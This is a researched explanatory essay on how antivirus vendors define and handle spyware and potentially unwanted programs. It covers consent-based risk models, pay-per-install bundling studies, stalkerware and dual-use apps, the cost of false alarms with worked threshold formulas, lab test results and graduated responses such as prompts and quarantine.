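- the collection, use and distribution of personal or other sensitive information

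The definition does not depend on the maker's purpose. Because of the "and/or", a program can meet it by failing on either consent or control. A program qualifies if the user agreed to install it but cannot remove it, or if it is easy to remove but was installed without consent.

This is a practical improvement, because an analyst can install a program, record every screen and then try to uninstall it. Two analysts who disagree about what a company wanted will at least see the same screens. They cannot see whether an ordinary user understood those screens, so the test still depends on a hidden mental state, the user's comprehension instead of the maker's intent. The screens are better evidence of comprehension than a program file is of intent, but they are still indirect.

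G DATA's rules start from intent but also rely heavily on consent. Under these rules, a silent installation does not count as agreed to, because the user never saw the license or privacy policy. The main exception is for network administrators installing software on a company's computers, but the license must designate the program for business use. Anything that gives the seller an extra benefit, such as mining cryptocurrency on the user's computer, must be disclosed outside the license during installation. Data collection that the program does not need must be off until the user turns it on.

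### The coalition's risk model

"Appropriate" consent leaves a lot open. The coalition therefore drew up a second document, the risk model, which it released in draft in October 2005. BetaNews' *Coalition Finalizes Spyware Definitions* (2006) reported the final version that January, after more than 100 comments. According to IT World Canada, the model judges a program's behavior by its effects on privacy, security and the user's experience. Press reports of the draft and final versions gave these examples:

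| Risk | Behavior |
|---|---|
| High | Installing without permission; intercepting email or instant messages; showing ads without revealing which program they come from |
| Medium | Changing the browser's home page or search engine; showing ads in pop-ups whose label identifies the source indirectly |
| Low | Collecting information with cookies; showing ads that clearly identify their source |

The Anti-Spyware Coalition gave consent its own ratings. Programs that people downloaded separately in clearly labeled packages scored well, and those that buried what they did in legal language scored badly, according to News On 6's *Anti-spyware coalition publish guidelines on risks*. ITBusiness.ca also listed ease of uninstalling among the factors. The coalition's rankings were general, and member vendors could decide how to weigh behavior against consent when choosing whether to quarantine or remove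 a program. MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Pushes Guidelines* noted that the guidelines had no legal force and did not state whether any particular product was harmful.

Suppose a company makes a toolbar called Tealbar and bundles it with a free video player. Tealbar changes the browser's search engine (medium risk), uses cookies to record which shops the user visits (low risk) and shows pop-up ads labeled with its name (medium risk). The user agrees to all this by accepting a license that covers it in the fourteenth paragraph.

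The reported rankings are words, so a vendor has to choose the numbers. For example, it could give one point for low risk, two for medium and five for high, subtract three for a separate, clearly labeled download, and flag any program that scores four or more.

| Version of Tealbar | Behavior | Consent | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled, with its terms in the license | 5 | 0 | 5 | Flag |
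| Separate, clearly labeled download | 5 | −3 | 2 | Allow |
| Separate download, but the ads hide their source | 8 | −3 | 5 | Flag |

The first two versions contain the same code, so a capability-based scanner would have to treat them alike. This one separates them by how the user got them, which is the main attraction of consent as a criterion. The result also depends on the vendor's numbers. Another vendor that gives only one point for medium risk would score the bundled version at three and allow it, and both vendors would be following the coalition's model.

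Subtracting points for consent can let a program pass when it shouldn't. A clearly labeled program that intercepts email would score five points for the interception, lose three for the label, and pass. That may be fine for someone archiving their own messages, but not if the messages belong to their spouse. A vendor can avoid this by not letting consent offset certain behaviors, or by checking who gave the consent.

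### What happens when makers can read the rules

Publishing criteria like these helps honest developers learn what to avoid and lets customers find out why a scanner flagged a program. When the coalition released its definitions, Microsoft's Mike Nash argued in BetaNews' *Coalition Offers Definition for 'Spyware'* that they would help developers "avoid the risk of writing deceptive software". BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines* reported that vendors also hoped common guidelines would protect them from lawsuits by advertising companies.

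But dishonest developers can read the criteria too. According to a summary of the Anti-Spyware Coalition's documents, critics warned that makers of unwanted software would avoid the characteristics listed in the definition and then present their programs as legitimate. The coalition replied that it had kept the wording flexible enough to prevent this. Its spokesman David McGuire also called the definition a "living document" in Redmond Channel Partner's *i spy* (2006), since spyware would keep changing.

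Some rules work even when a company follows them only to avoid detection. If Tealbar's maker reads that unattributed ads are high risk and puts its name on every ad, users can tell which program to remove. A rule that requires a consent screen is easier to game. The screen is supposed to show that users understood what they were installing, but a company can add one that almost nobody reads. So vendors can safely publish a rule when obeying it removes the harm, but should expect companies to game a rule that relies on a sign of good conduct that is easy to fake.

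Some of the "cleanup" utilities that Thomas and colleagues studied warned of thousands of items slowing down the computer and kept producing pop-ups until the user paid $30 to $40 or uninstalled the program. Fake antivirus programs make money in a similar way. But the utilities did delete some files, which gave some minimal basis for saying they improved the system, and antivirus products classed them as unwanted instead of malicious.

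Malwarebytes, another security company, publishes criteria but keeps the right to depart from them. Its *PUP Reconsideration Information* includes practices such as fake installers, exaggerated scan results and difficult removal, along with broad grounds such as mostly negative user feedback and "in general hurting or diminishing end user experience". The company sometimes lists a program as a PUP even though it does not neatly fit any criterion, explaining that "we use our judgment". It may also change the criteria without notice, because it regards makers of unwanted software as sophisticated businesses with big budgets that quickly develop new forms of it.

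Discretion makes the rules harder to game, but it also means honest developers can't be sure in advance that their products will pass. Outsiders also have trouble telling justified exceptions from careless ones. Malwarebytes admits that it sometimes gets things wrong and invites software makers to ask for reconsideration. The spyware researcher Eric Howes had defended such discretion years earlier, telling eWEEK that a list of objectionable business practices can be subjective but is the only approach that works for consumers.

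In practice, rules and judgement differ only in degree. G DATA states that its analysts strictly follow its published guidelines, but those guidelines include the seller's reputation and whether the seller benefits disproportionately compared with the user, and two analysts could easily assess these differently. The coalition's model has also remained in use since the arguments of 2005. EnigmaSoft's *SpyHunter's Threat Assessment Criteria* still cites parts of it, alongside certification criteria from the company AppEsteem and EnigmaSoft's own additions.

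### Eight programs for one click

The consent test came under the most commercial pressure from bundled installers. In commercial pay-per-install, a software company pays a network to get its program onto people's computers. The network bundles that program and several others with something people want, such as a free media player, and pays whoever distributes the bundle. Thomas and colleagues show one installation screen where accepting "Express Install" installed eight additional programs. In their view, deceptive networks relied on such screens to meet consent requirements in name only.

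Their 2016 study followed four large networks for a year, from January 8, 2015. The team, mostly Google employees, worked out how each network's installer asked for programs to offer, then wrote software that sent the same requests every hour from computers in the United States. They collected 446,852 offers for 1,211 distinct products, ran the programs on isolated machines and checked them with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. The networks distributed about 160 families of software in an average week, and 59% of them were flagged as unwanted by at least one engine.

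A program counted as flagged if just one of 61 engines detected it, so a single false alarm was enough. The differences between networks are more informative. Antivirus engines flagged 85% of the families that InstallMonetizer distributed each week but only 20% of those from OpenCandy, which mostly carried games and antivirus products. Bundling could therefore deliver fairly acceptable software, though four networks seen from one country may not represent the whole business.

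The installers' background behavior is stronger evidence against the networks. Before showing an offer, the installer could check which antivirus products the computer had, and a fifth of the distinct offers used this check to avoid computers with particular products. Some programs stayed dormant for 20 days, so a user who began seeing extra advertising would have had little reason to connect it with a media player installed three weeks earlier. That weakens the user's control as well as consent, since people cannot remove a program they don't suspect. When Google's Safe Browsing service began checking downloads for unwanted software, the networks switched to compressed files, then to more obscure formats, and finally to password-protected files.

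Safe Browsing issued more than 60 million warnings a week about these bundles, nearly three times as many as for malware. One person can trigger several warnings, and a warning does not mean that a computer was infected. Google's opt-in cleanup tool for Chrome found tens of millions of installations of unwanted software over the year, and 14 of the 15 most common families were also paying for installations through the four networks. Google chose which families the tool would look for partly from users' complaints, so the tool's count depends less on antivirus vendors' opinions of what people should not want.

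In the other 2016 study, *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero used records from 3.9 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the antivirus company Symantec. The records covered 19 months from January 2013. They found software from publishers of potentially unwanted programs on 54% of the computers. The largest such publisher, Perion Network, had software on about a million of them, more than the graphics company NVIDIA.

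Kotzias and colleagues describe 54% as a lower bound because they left out programs without a digital signature. But they also counted a publisher as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines had flagged more than 5% of its files. They then included every computer with any of that publisher's programs, even a single harmless one, which pushes the figure up. "Around half" is probably as precise as the method allows, and it describes Windows computers more than a decade ago. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020), a later study by Kotzias and others, found that between 10% and 24% of users' phones encountered at least one unwanted app over four months of 2019.

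The Symantec records also show how agreeing to one program can lead to others. When a program with a known publisher downloaded an unwanted program, the downloader was usually an unwanted program itself. Kotzias and colleagues put the share at 65%, but the counts they report, 21.2 million out of 28.6 million, come to 74%. The 24 pay-per-install services they identified accounted for about a quarter of the 28.6 million downloads. The records do not include what appeared on the screen, so they cannot show how many users agreed, or what they agreed to.

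Even so, the consent requirement had some effect. Kotzias and colleagues explain that unwanted programs do not install themselves silently because most antivirus vendors would then class them as malware. They found that unwanted programs and malware mostly spread separately, with only 5,586 cases of an unwanted program delivering malware. Companies apparently showed users a consent screen, which vendors could check for, but gave them as little real choice as vendors would allow.

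Bundling also shows why vendors were right to stop relying on the maker's intent. A toolbar company may not know what tricks a distributor used to get its program installed, and the distributor may not know what the network will add to the bundle. Each can then truthfully say it meant no harm. G DATA therefore holds a software company responsible for its partners' violations. That is harsh on a company deceived by a rogue distributor, but the company chose to pay for installations and can find out where they came from more easily than the user can.

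### When someone else gives the consent

Stalkerware is software that people use to spy on a partner's phone. The person who installs it knows what it does and wants it to work. On the coalition's scale, an app that an abusive husband deliberately downloads from a clearly labeled page would score well on consent, even though his wife, who carries the phone, never agreed to it.

The coalition's definition can cover this case if the vendor counts the wife as the user. She has lost control over the collection and distribution of her personal information, which is the definition's third item. But the definition is hard to apply, because a scan shows only one phone and one approved installation. A vendor can treat spying apps that hide from the person carrying the phone as stalkerware, since their design shows that they are meant to be secret. But many abusers use apps that don't hide anything,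 such as Google Maps or Find My Friends, which millions of families use to share their locations.

Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues tested anti-spyware apps on this problem in 2018. According to the slides *IPV spyware*, they found 40 apps in Google's Play Store that claimed to detect spyware. They ran the anti-spyware apps one at a time on a phone that held apps relevant to partner surveillance, and recorded what each one flagged. None of the anti-spyware apps was adequate, because they did not flag dual-use apps as threats. But the slides also state that dual-use apps "will/should remain on stores", which implies that they have legitimate uses. A scanner that labeled every family locator as spyware would have done better in this test, but it would have been less useful to most of its customers.

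The researchers responded with a scanner that lists dual-use apps as well as conventional spyware, which they used in weekly clinics at New York City's Family Justice Centers (Route Fifty, 2019). Between November 2018 and May 2019 they met with 44 survivors of abuse. Nicola Dell, who led the team, said that abusers very often use apps like Find My Friends "both with and without" the victims' knowledge. A long list of possible threats is useful in a clinic because someone can go through it with the phone's owner and ask which apps she installed and who can see her location. If an antivirus product sent the same list to everyone, most of it would be false alarms.

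Poveda (2022), in *What are “dual-use” apps?*, wrote that antivirus apps had become better at finding stalkerware but that dual-use apps were still a concern. Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022), in *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, explained that such apps are easy to obtain because they have legitimate uses, such as locating children. *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (2022) also states that anti-spyware often does not identify dual-use apps as threats, but it does so while discussing Chatterjee's earlier work, so it adds little independent evidence.

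The difference between the two groups of apps is consistent with scanners recognizing a purpose only when it shows in the design. The purpose of a hidden app that copies someone's messages is clear from its design. Judging a location-sharing app depends on whether the person carrying the phone knows about the sharing and freely agreed to it, and only she can answer that. A vendor can tell her that somebody can see her location and let her decide what it means. Even that has a risk, since an abuser who checks her phone may read the message first.

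## What false alarms cost

Even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms, because malicious files are rare. Suppose a company scans one million files, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its scanner catches 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Malicious | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Allowed | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| All files | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

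The scanner misses just ten malicious files, but only 990 of its 10,980 alarms, or about 9%, are correct, so anyone who investigates them will mostly find harmless files.

Catching all 1,000 malicious files would raise the share of correct alarms only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and 91% of all alarms would then be correct. The share also depends on where the scanner runs. If half the files were malicious, as they might be in a collection assembled for a test, 99% of the original scanner's alarms would be correct.

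### When blocking costs less than allowing

Whether a 9% chance of harm justifies blocking a file depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the file is harmful, C_false the cost of blocking a harmless file, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is a mistake only if the file is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Allowing the file is a mistake only if it is harmful, so that costs p × C_miss on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

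p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

The threshold for blocking a file depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. *Guidelines to False Positive Testing* (2016), from AMTSO, the antivirus industry's testing standards organization, quotes the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and asks whether antivirus users would agree. If a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss, a scanner should block a file only when the probability of harm exceeds 10/11, or 91%. A company that fears ransomware might instead consider a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 1/11, or 9.1%. At that threshold, the alarms in the example above are almost exactly at the break-even point.

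Most files are far from either threshold. A known virus is almost certainly harmful and a word processor almost certainly isn't, so vendors that weigh misses and false alarms very differently will still agree about both. Dual-use tools are harder to classify. In the earlier example, thieves had installed 50 of 1,000 identical remote-control programs, so every copy had a 5% probability of harm. Blocking them all would cause 950 false alarms, and allowing them all would cause 50 misses. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the 50 misses are as bad as 500 false alarms, so the scanner should allow the programs. If a miss is 30 times as bad, they are as bad as 1,500 false alarms, so the scanner should block the programs. Blocking becomes the better choice when a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

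Two vendors could therefore agree on all the facts about a program like Radmin and still classify it differently, because they have different customers. A retired couple who have never used a help desk lose very little if their scanner blocks a remote-control program, but a thief who used one to get into their bank account could cost them a lot. An IT provider needs the same program to reach its clients' computers. AI developers also have to decide how likely harm must be before they block a request, and a developer that deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless has set that threshold below 50%.

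The harm from a false alarm also depends on the file. AMTSO recommends considering how critical the file is, how many people use it and how easily they can get it back. Losing Notepad is a nuisance, but a computer can become useless if it loses a file that Windows needs to start.

### What users lost

On April 21, 2010, McAfee sent its corporate customers a faulty antivirus update. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, reported that the update identified svchost.exe, a valid Windows system file, as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. Many of those computers then restarted repeatedly. CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, and that state police in Kentucky had to shut down the computers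 in their patrol cars. Computers stuck in the cycle could not receive a repair over the network, so technicians had to fix each one in person.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Reed (2010), in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*, reports that about 8,000 of the university's 25,000 computers were offline. This is one of the more reliable counts because it came from the organization that owned the machines. Some staff worked on paper, but a spokeswoman said that no patient care was compromised. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* includes both McAfee's estimate that the update affected less than half of one percent of its enterprise accounts and a report that 50,000 computers failed at a single multinational. Both could be true, since one account can cover a very large company. Dark Reading's *McAfee Offers Compensation To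 Enterprise Customers Hit By Faulty AV Update* repeats a much higher estimate of 12 to 15 million machines, but it came from one unnamed industry source.

McAfee said that a recent change to its testing environment had let the faulty update through, according to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Apologizes for Win XP Antivirus Meltdown*. The company also admitted to customers that it had not tested the update on Service Pack 3 with the affected version of its scanner. The risk itself was easy to judge. Svchost.exe was almost certainly harmless and losing it would do serious damage, so no plausible weighting of missed threats against false alarms would have justified removing it.

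McAfee promised to reimburse "reasonable expenses" for customers who had already paid for professional help. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) called this unusual. Some security companies had offered insurance against malware their products missed, but they rarely covered damage from false alarms. A vendor that pays for its misses but not its false alarms has a financial reason to block too readily, although the false alarms may still lose it customers.

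Sixteen years later, Microsoft made a similar mistake. A Defender update released on April 30, 2026 flagged two root certificates from the company DigiCert as a Trojan and quarantined them. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and signed programs to trust. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reported that Defender rated the supposed threat "severe". According to Notebookcheck, the certificates are on virtually every Windows machine, and the faulty detection was connected to a real attack on DigiCert earlier that month. Some administrators spent hours looking for the cause of failed services, and others believed the alarm and reinstalled Windows. Microsoft said it had updated the alert logic, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*.

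Some false alarms are much easier to undo. On September 2, 2026, Defender flagged Google Search links as potentially malicious for Office 365 customers, and TechSpot reported that Microsoft fixed the problem after about seven and a half hours. The error must have affected many people, but nobody had to repair a computer by hand.

### What small developers lost

A false alarm also harms the developer of the blocked program, who usually has no contract with the antivirus vendor. NirSoft publishes more than 100 small Windows utilities, including tools that recover forgotten passwords. NirSoft's *Antivirus companies cause a big headache to small developers* (2009) describes daily emails to its developer from people who believed the tools were infected. Other users reported bugs or broken links, unaware that their security software had silently deleted the program or blocked the website. ZoneAlarm,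 a security product, showed visitors a warning that the site "has been known to distribute spyware". The developer wrote to the address ZoneAlarm gave for reporting mistakes, but the message bounced.

Reporting each false alarm was not practical either. The developer had more than 100 tools and dozens of vendors to contact, and thought the work could take a full-time employee. Most vendors either did not answer or sent an automatic reply saying the file was infected, and the alarms they fixed usually came back under a new name. CoolSoft's *False positives are a plague for small developers* (2017) describes the same pattern. Baidu's antivirus flagged a program that people had downloaded thousands of times, and Baidu removed the detection a few days after that program's developer complained. The alarm returned, and a second product flagged the program too. This developer also complained that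 vendors never explain what triggered an alarm, but accepted their reason, that malware authors would use the explanation to hide better.

NirSoft's developer believed that large companies got better treatment because they had good lawyers. The example given was PsExec, a tool for running programs on a distant computer, which some scanners flagged as a virus until Microsoft owned its maker, Sysinternals, and then all of them passed it. Fear of a lawsuit may partly explain this, but popularity probably matters too. *Details of False Alarms* (2026), by the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, notes that when a file has hundreds of thousands of users, vendors usually approve it in advance or notice and fix a false alarm very quickly. A mistake about a program with 80 users can last for years because hardly anyone reports it.

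Under the threshold formula, a vendor that ignores harm to the developer sets its threshold too low. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm to the user and a miss does ten, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. If the false alarm also does one unit of harm to the developer, through lost users and time spent on email, the total is two and the threshold rises to 2/12, or 16.7%. A vendor that counts only harm to its own customers would therefore block a program with a 12% chance of being harmful, even though allowing it would be better for everyone taken together.

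More accurate labels would prevent some of this harm. AMTSO gives the example of Serv-U, a file-transfer program that can correctly be detected as riskware, though calling it a Trojan is a false positive. NirSoft's developer also preferred "Riskware" to "Trojan", but noted that the scanner often deleted or quarantined the tool anyway, and that some users thought "Riskware" was the name of the virus they had caught.

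In 2015 NirSoft ranked the 57 antivirus engines on VirusTotal by how they treated its tools. BetaNews' *NirSoft rates antivirus engines for false positives* (2015) says engines earned bonus points for an accurate description, such as "passwordrevealer", and lost points for a wrong one. According to gHacks' *Nirsoft publishes antivirus list of shame*, Malwarebytes scored 83 with 11 alerts, Trend Micro scored 67 with 24, and Bkav scored −1,280.5. Softpedia's *A flawed methodology, but interesting results nevertheless* objected that the ranking covered only NirSoft's own programs. The scoring is also flawed, because an engine that detected nothing would presumably do very well. The ranking is good evidence that vendors treated the same tools very differently, but it doesn't reliably show which vendor was right.

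### When administrators stop believing the alarm

False alarms can also make it easier for real malware to get in. One reader who commented on NirSoft's article had started turning off antivirus software before plugging in a USB drive of utilities, because Norton kept deleting them. Another pointed out that this habit would be dangerous if malware infected one of the tools.

Attackers created that situation with Ammyy Admin, a remote-control program. In 2016 Kaspersky noticed that Ammyy Admin had recently been installed on computers infected with Lurk, a Trojan used to rob Russian bank accounts. *Trojanized Remote-Access Tool Spreads Malware* recounts that Kaspersky concluded somebody had broken into the program's official website and was delivering Lurk along with the genuine product. Kaspersky warned the maker repeatedly between February and June. The maker promptly removed the malware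 each time, but it soon came back. After Russian police arrested Lurk's suspected creators, the site began distributing a different Trojan.

Kaspersky's scanner could detect the malware, but the company's researchers worried that administrators would assume the alarm was the usual false positive about a remote-control tool, and might then turn off protection or exempt the file from scanning. Vasily Berdnikov, a security expert there, thought the criminals were counting on this. His explanation is plausible, but Kaspersky did not report how many administrators dismissed the warning.

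An administrator who did so would have had a good reason. If every clean copy of Ammyy Admin sets off an alarm, an alarm on the next copy doesn't show whether that copy is infected. The name of the threat still could. If a scanner has always labeled the clean program riskware, the administrator can notice when it suddenly reports a banking Trojan, but if it has labeled the clean program a Trojan for years, the real warning looks like all the others. Vendors therefore have a security reason to label dual-use tools accurately, besides fairness to the people who make them.

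### How testers made false alarms count

If testers measured only detection, a vendor could get an excellent score by flagging almost everything. The main laboratories therefore test clean files as well. AV-TEST, for example, scores false alarms under "usability", and its *Test Modules under Windows* explains that such alarms can disrupt work as much as malware can.

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products in March 2026 on Windows 11 with default settings. The laboratory scanned 10,000 recent malware samples with each product and ran any that the product missed, to see whether it would stop them from changing the system. It then scanned and ran a separate collection of clean files to check for false alarms, counting several alarms on the same application as one. AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if the product raises more than ten false alarms.

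F-Secure missed only two of the 10,000 samples, tying for the best protection in the test, but the penalty for its 19 false alarms kept it from the top award. Microsoft missed seven samples and received the top award because it had only three false alarms. The number of false alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, with an average of 14.

Some vendors are better than others at telling harmful files from harmless ones. Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms and missed only three samples, while Panda had the most false alarms and missed 83. Vendors sometimes present false alarms as an unavoidable result of better protection, but that trade-off applies within a single product and does not explain the differences between products.

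One round of testing is not enough to judge a product. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test March 2025* (2025) and *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) show that a product's false-alarm count can change a lot in six months.

| Product | March 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 27 | 3 |
| McAfee | 15 | 46 | 14 |
| Malwarebytes | 53 | 28 | 23 |
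| F-Secure | 65 | 45 | 19 |
| Panda | 35 | 85 | 54 |

Kaspersky's count is consistently low, but Microsoft would have looked very different to someone choosing a scanner in October 2025 than to someone choosing in April 2026. The results are counts, not rates, so they can rank the products but can't show how realistic the 1% in the worked example is.

AV-Comparatives does not base its ratings on how many people use a file, although AMTSO recommends taking this into account. An experiment from March 2010, described in AMTSO's guidelines, shows why that is difficult. Andreas Clementi of AV-Comparatives sent antivirus companies the hashes of 11 clean files and asked how common and how important each file was. The seven companies that took part spent between 20 minutes and six hours on the task. Their answers were consistent and correct on both questions for only one file. One company rated the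 prevalence of IKEA's home planner, which had perhaps a million users, as very high, and two rated it as low. Clementi also lost €100, because quarantining one of the files disabled a digital encyclopedia, which then needed a serial number he could no longer find.

AV-Comparatives does not count alarms on "cracks, keygens, or other highly questionable tools", which is the test's biggest limitation for grayware. Cracks remove a program's copy protection, and keygens (key generators) produce fake license keys. The exclusion is reasonable because many corporate customers ask vendors to detect such programs, and counting those alarms as mistakes would penalize vendors for doing what their customers want. But it also lets vendors flag anything in this category without lowering their scores, and the wording is broad enough to cover some hacking tools. Testers therefore put more pressure on vendors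 over ordinary software, where the right answer is clear, than over the tools that are hardest to classify.

Some programs that NirSoft's developer defended are still in the clean set. The 2009 article listed AutoHotkey, a free program that automates keystrokes and mouse clicks, among the tools that scanners constantly flagged. In March 2026, Malwarebytes and Panda flagged part of an AutoHotkey package, and AV-Comparatives counted both alarms as false.

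### Whether vendors copy each other's verdicts

A developer can resolve a false alarm with one vendor and then find that others have adopted it. AMTSO's guidelines describe such a case involving AreaBluetooth, a program that sends advertising to nearby phones. One vendor flagged it by mistake, and while that vendor corrected its error, several others began to detect the program as malware because of the first alarm. The guidelines do not name the vendors or explain how the verdict spread.

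AV-Comparatives has more recent evidence. When it tells vendors about their false alarms, some reply that the file must be malware because other products on a multi-scanning service detect it. The laboratory rejects this argument as "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe, unfortunately". It hears these replies first-hand, but it does not name the vendors or say how many there are, so they have not had to answer the charge in public. Vendors who reply this way are admitting that they treat other products' verdicts as evidence, which falls short of copying them automatically.

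Matching verdicts alone don't prove that one vendor copied another. In March 2026, 15 of the 20 products flagged the same clean package, Thinkgrinder. But many of these products share a detection engine. G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's, AVG and Norton use Avast's, and F-Secure, Fortect and TotalAV use Avira's, so the 15 alarms came from about eight engines. The Avast and Avira engines may not be fully independent either, because both named the file "MalwareX" and Gen Digital owns both brands. The remaining vendors could have reached the same wrong answer separately if the package resembled malware. CoolSoft's second alarm could have the same explanation.

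A vendor can sensibly consider what others have found. If eight companies have examined a file independently and all think it is malicious, they are probably right. But if seven of them relied on the first, the eight verdicts contain no more information than one, though they look much more convincing. This also affects research on unwanted software. The four-engine minimum that Kotzias and colleagues used gives less protection against one vendor's mistake if the four engines share data or follow each other.

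When vendors copy a false detection, the developer has to appeal to each of them, because an appeal to the first vendor doesn't correct the copies. Another vendor may later treat any of those copies as evidence that the file is malicious.

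## Responses between blocking and allowing

The threshold formula applies to a scanner that can only block or allow a file. Most products also have milder responses, which suit programs that are probably harmless but too risky to ignore. For a graduated response, the vendor chooses the label customers see, the default action (what the product does unless someone changes its settings), and how anyone who disagrees can get the decision reversed.

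A vendor can choose the label and the action separately. In block mode, Microsoft's Defender gives unwanted programs a mild label, the prefix "PUA:", but quarantines them and notifies the user in the same format it uses for malware. For stalkerware, Kaspersky combined a strong label with a mild action. It used to give commercial spying apps the same "not-a-virus" notice as adware, and Kaspersky's *The stalkerware problem, and its solution* concedes that people may take that to mean the app is fine. Kaspersky's *Could someone be spying on you through your phone?* (2019) announced a separate Privacy Alert, which warns the phone's owner about the spying and lets her decide what to do. According to CyberScoop, the alert offers to delete or quarantine the app. Deleting it automatically could be dangerous, because the abuser would immediately know it was gone and might become violent.

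### From no alert to a block

The mildest response is to show no alert. Kaspersky's *Not-a-Virus* explains that the company's consumer product does not report riskware unless the customer turns on an option to detect "other software". If riskware starts downloading malware, Kaspersky still reclassifies it as a Trojan and blocks it, whatever the setting. That rule should cause few false alarms, but it would miss a thief who uses a remote-control program only to look through someone's bank account.

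Defender's audit mode also shows the user nothing. It logs the unwanted programs it finds but takes no action against them. Microsoft recommends that companies start with this mode, since an administrator can see from the log which of the company's own tools Defender would have blocked.

The next option is to notify the user without acting on the program. Kaspersky shows "not-a-virus" notices in a yellow frame and keeps red frames for malware. A customer who turns on riskware detection gets a notice, but the product does not block or delete anything by default. The notice names the program's function, such as remote administration, instead of using the word "riskware". That should keep people from mistaking "Riskware" for the name of a virus, as some of NirSoft's users did.

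A prompt goes further by asking the user to decide. ESET's *Potentially unwanted applications* describes the choices in the company's antivirus products. The user can clean the file (or disconnect, if it is still downloading) or ignore the warning. Under the advanced options, the user can also exclude either the file or every file with the same detection name. Excluding a detection name also covers future downloads, so someone who does it to stop an annoying window may be accepting programs they have never seen.

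Quarantine moves the file to a place where it cannot run, and the user can restore it later. Until then, the program stops working, as Fan Control did when Defender quarantined its driver.

At the top of the scale, the product blocks a program and gives the user little or no say. F-Secure blocks both "potentially unwanted applications" and a worse group, "unwanted applications", which have many questionable traits. A user with administrator rights can exclude a program they trust from the first group, but F-Secure's guidelines list no such exception for the second. EnigmaSoft draws a similar line with a threat score from 0 to 10. A maker that obtains clear consent can get a program scoring 1 to 3 reclassified as safe, but EnigmaSoft typically ignores consent at 7 or above.

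### When a prompt is worth showing

A prompt helps only if enough people heed it. In the earlier example, thieves installed 50 of 1,000 identical remote-control programs, and a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the interruption from each prompt is a twentieth as bad as a false alarm, and everyone who wants the program keeps it.

| Response | Misses | False alarms | Interruptions | Total cost |
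|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every copy | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Block every copy | 0 | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Prompt, and 25 of the 50 victims remove it | 250 | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Prompt, and 2 of the 50 victims remove it | 480 | 0 | 50 | 530 |

With these numbers, prompting is better than allowing every copy if more than five of the 50 victims heed the warning. However, these victims may be unusually likely to ignore it. The people who installed MSP360's program had already approved a Windows prompt. In the fake refund scam, the criminal stayed in contact with the victim throughout and could have told them which button to press.

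People also learn to dismiss prompts when they see too many. Windows Vista asked for approval so often that users complained, and DV Hardware's *Microsoft* (2009) reported that a senior executive had cited a study of "click fatigue" as a reason to reduce the number of prompts. Microsoft expected Windows 7 to show 29% fewer. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, the new default asked only when a program tried to change the computer, and no longer asked when people changed Windows settings themselves. An antivirus product that questions every administrative tool would probably have the same problem, although the Windows prompts were requests for permission rather than antivirus warnings.

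Google's Chrome browser now separates suspicious downloads from dangerous ones. It shows a gray triangle for files Google is less certain about and a red stop sign for files it is confident are harmful (9to5Google, 2024). Google (2024) reported that people then bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them more quickly. The redesign also gave the warnings more room and clearer wording, so the two levels may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that people pay more attention to warnings when a product distinguishes possible threats from those it is confident about.

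### Who chooses the default

ESET has separate detection settings for three groups of programs. The installer asks customers whether to detect potentially unwanted applications. By default, ESET detects suspicious applications but not "potentially unsafe applications", its term for legitimate tools such as keyloggers and password crackers.

In *Potentially unsafe applications*, Sacles (2011) asked on a support forum why ESET left detection of these applications off by default. Aryeh Goretsky, an ESET researcher, replied that he enabled detection of both unwanted and unsafe applications on every machine he administered. But he worried that an administrator who used one of these applications to manage hundreds or thousands of workstations might "suddenly" find it in quarantine and lose hours of work time.

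Goretsky gave a more general reason in an interview that ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity (2011), published a month later. He said that whether customers allowed unwanted programs was "ultimately their choice, not ours". That is a good argument for asking people during installation, but a weaker one for a setting that is off by default, because someone who has never heard of the setting hasn't chosen anything. The default for unsafe applications protects the administrator's tools but not people like the retired couple, who are unlikely to look in the advanced menu.

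Microsoft's *Potentially unwanted apps are blocked by default* explains that the May 2020 update gave everyone running Windows 10 a feature that blocks unwanted programs, but users had to turn it on. In August 2021, Microsoft turned it on for them. TechRadar's *This Windows 10 antivirus update will automatically block potentially unwanted apps* noted that enterprise customers already had it on.

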